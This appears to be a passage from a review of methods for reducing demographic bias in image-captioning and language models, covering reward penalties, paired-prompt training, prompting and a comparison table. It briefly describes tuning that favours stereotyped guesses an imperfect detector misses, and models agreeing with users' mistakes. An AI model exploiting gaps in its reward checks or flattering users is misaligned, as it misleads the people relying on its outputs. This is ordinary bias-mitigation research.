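Calculating a separate penalty for every photograph is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty that keeps the average rate constant. The difference between groups can still grow while the average stays the same. Suppose a model guesses a job in 30% of captions for men and 30% for women, and the guess raises the reward by 0.6 for men and 0.2 for women. With equal numbers of each and λ = 5, a penalty of about 0.44 keeps the average at 30%, but guesses rise to 49% for men and fall to 11% for women.

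The penalty also requires a reliable detector of the habit during training. Suppose the detector misses one guess in five and makes no other mistakes. In the example with a penalty of 0.41, guessing rises from 30% to 50% at λ = 5, and to 84% at λ = 10, because tuning favours the guesses the detector misses. A list of job titles would catch "boss" but not "gives her instructions", so a detector for captions has to interpret both the sentence and the photograph.

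Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found that responses chosen by best-of-N then agreed less with users' mistakes. Nobody seems to have tried the penalty on captions.

### Training for the same answer to different people

Demir and colleagues tried to remove differences between groups rather than keep an average rate low. They used 1,737 pairs of prompts that differ only in the person's race or gender and have the same right answer.

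The best of the four methods they tested scores both sets of answers under the same prompt, so that any constant the reward model adds for that prompt cancels. A program first swaps words such as "she" and "he" in the answers from the other prompt. Training then tries to make this quantity small:

$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')]-\mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

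Here $y$ is an answer to prompt $x$, $y'$ is an answer to the matching prompt $x'$, and $\tau$ is the word swap.

The starting model, Qwen3-4B after SFT on prompts that mention no people, treated the groups almost equally but wasn't very helpful. All the methods made it about as helpful as ordinary reinforcement learning did. The best method got the highest scores from three language models that judged whether answers had the same substance and tone for each group, but these scores are noisy, with a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.26. None of the methods stopped the differences between groups from growing, and by the end the gap in yes-or-no decisions about people was far larger than at the start.

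A simpler method, which makes the next-word probabilities similar under both prompts, did well on multiple-choice tests but poorly on full answers. When asked how to reach a savings goal, a model trained this way referred a Black user to Black-led institutions and churches but told a white user that race was irrelevant.

Some questions need different answers for different groups, such as a request for notable female or male film-makers. In another experiment, Demir and colleagues trained a model on both kinds of question but applied the correction only where the answers should match. The judges rated the model's answers to the other questions about as highly as before training. But on multiple-choice questions that require treating groups differently, the model got fewer right than one trained without the correction.

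For captions, the matching prompts would be photographs that differ only in a person's apparent gender or skin tone. The method could stop a captioning model from writing "boss" mainly for men, but only if the reward model scores "boss" differently from the word the captioning model uses for women. It wouldn't stop a model from calling everyone a boss, because that treats the groups equally.

### Choosing between the methods

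Prompting requires no training and sometimes reduces bias the most. Zhang and colleagues also tested a two-step prompt that first hides the social groups and then tells the model to ignore stereotypes. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's bias score from 10.0 to 0.7, while DPO cut it only to 6.3. But when the prompt included stereotyped sentences, the two-step method barely helped the 7B model and raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 4.6 to 16.8.

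Of the earlier image and video experiments, the one that tuned a generator to favour women gives the best evidence that the choice of preference pairs can shift a bias. Adding CIDEr to CLIPScore corrected the reward's gender bias, but it may not have corrected how the reward scores guesses that caption writers share.

| Method | What it needs | What it misses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the training captions | Someone to check each caption against its image | Habits from pre-training, and guesses that later tuning rewards | Near-perfect control of wording in Mahesh's template task, but no direct test on guesses in captions |
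| Balancing the pairs | Pairs that differ only in the habit, and others that protect true details | Guesses that appear in both captions | Small drops with *GenderAlign*, a large shift in videos, and a reported reduction in disability captions without figures |
| Correcting the reward | A detector that can use the image, or closely matched photographs | Guesses the detector overlooks, or guesses made equally for every group | Slower growth of group differences in text, with the penalty untested on captions |
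| Prompting | An instruction in every request | Requests without the instruction, and habits it doesn't cover | Large drops in speculation about disability, but unreliable results when the prompt contains stereotypes |
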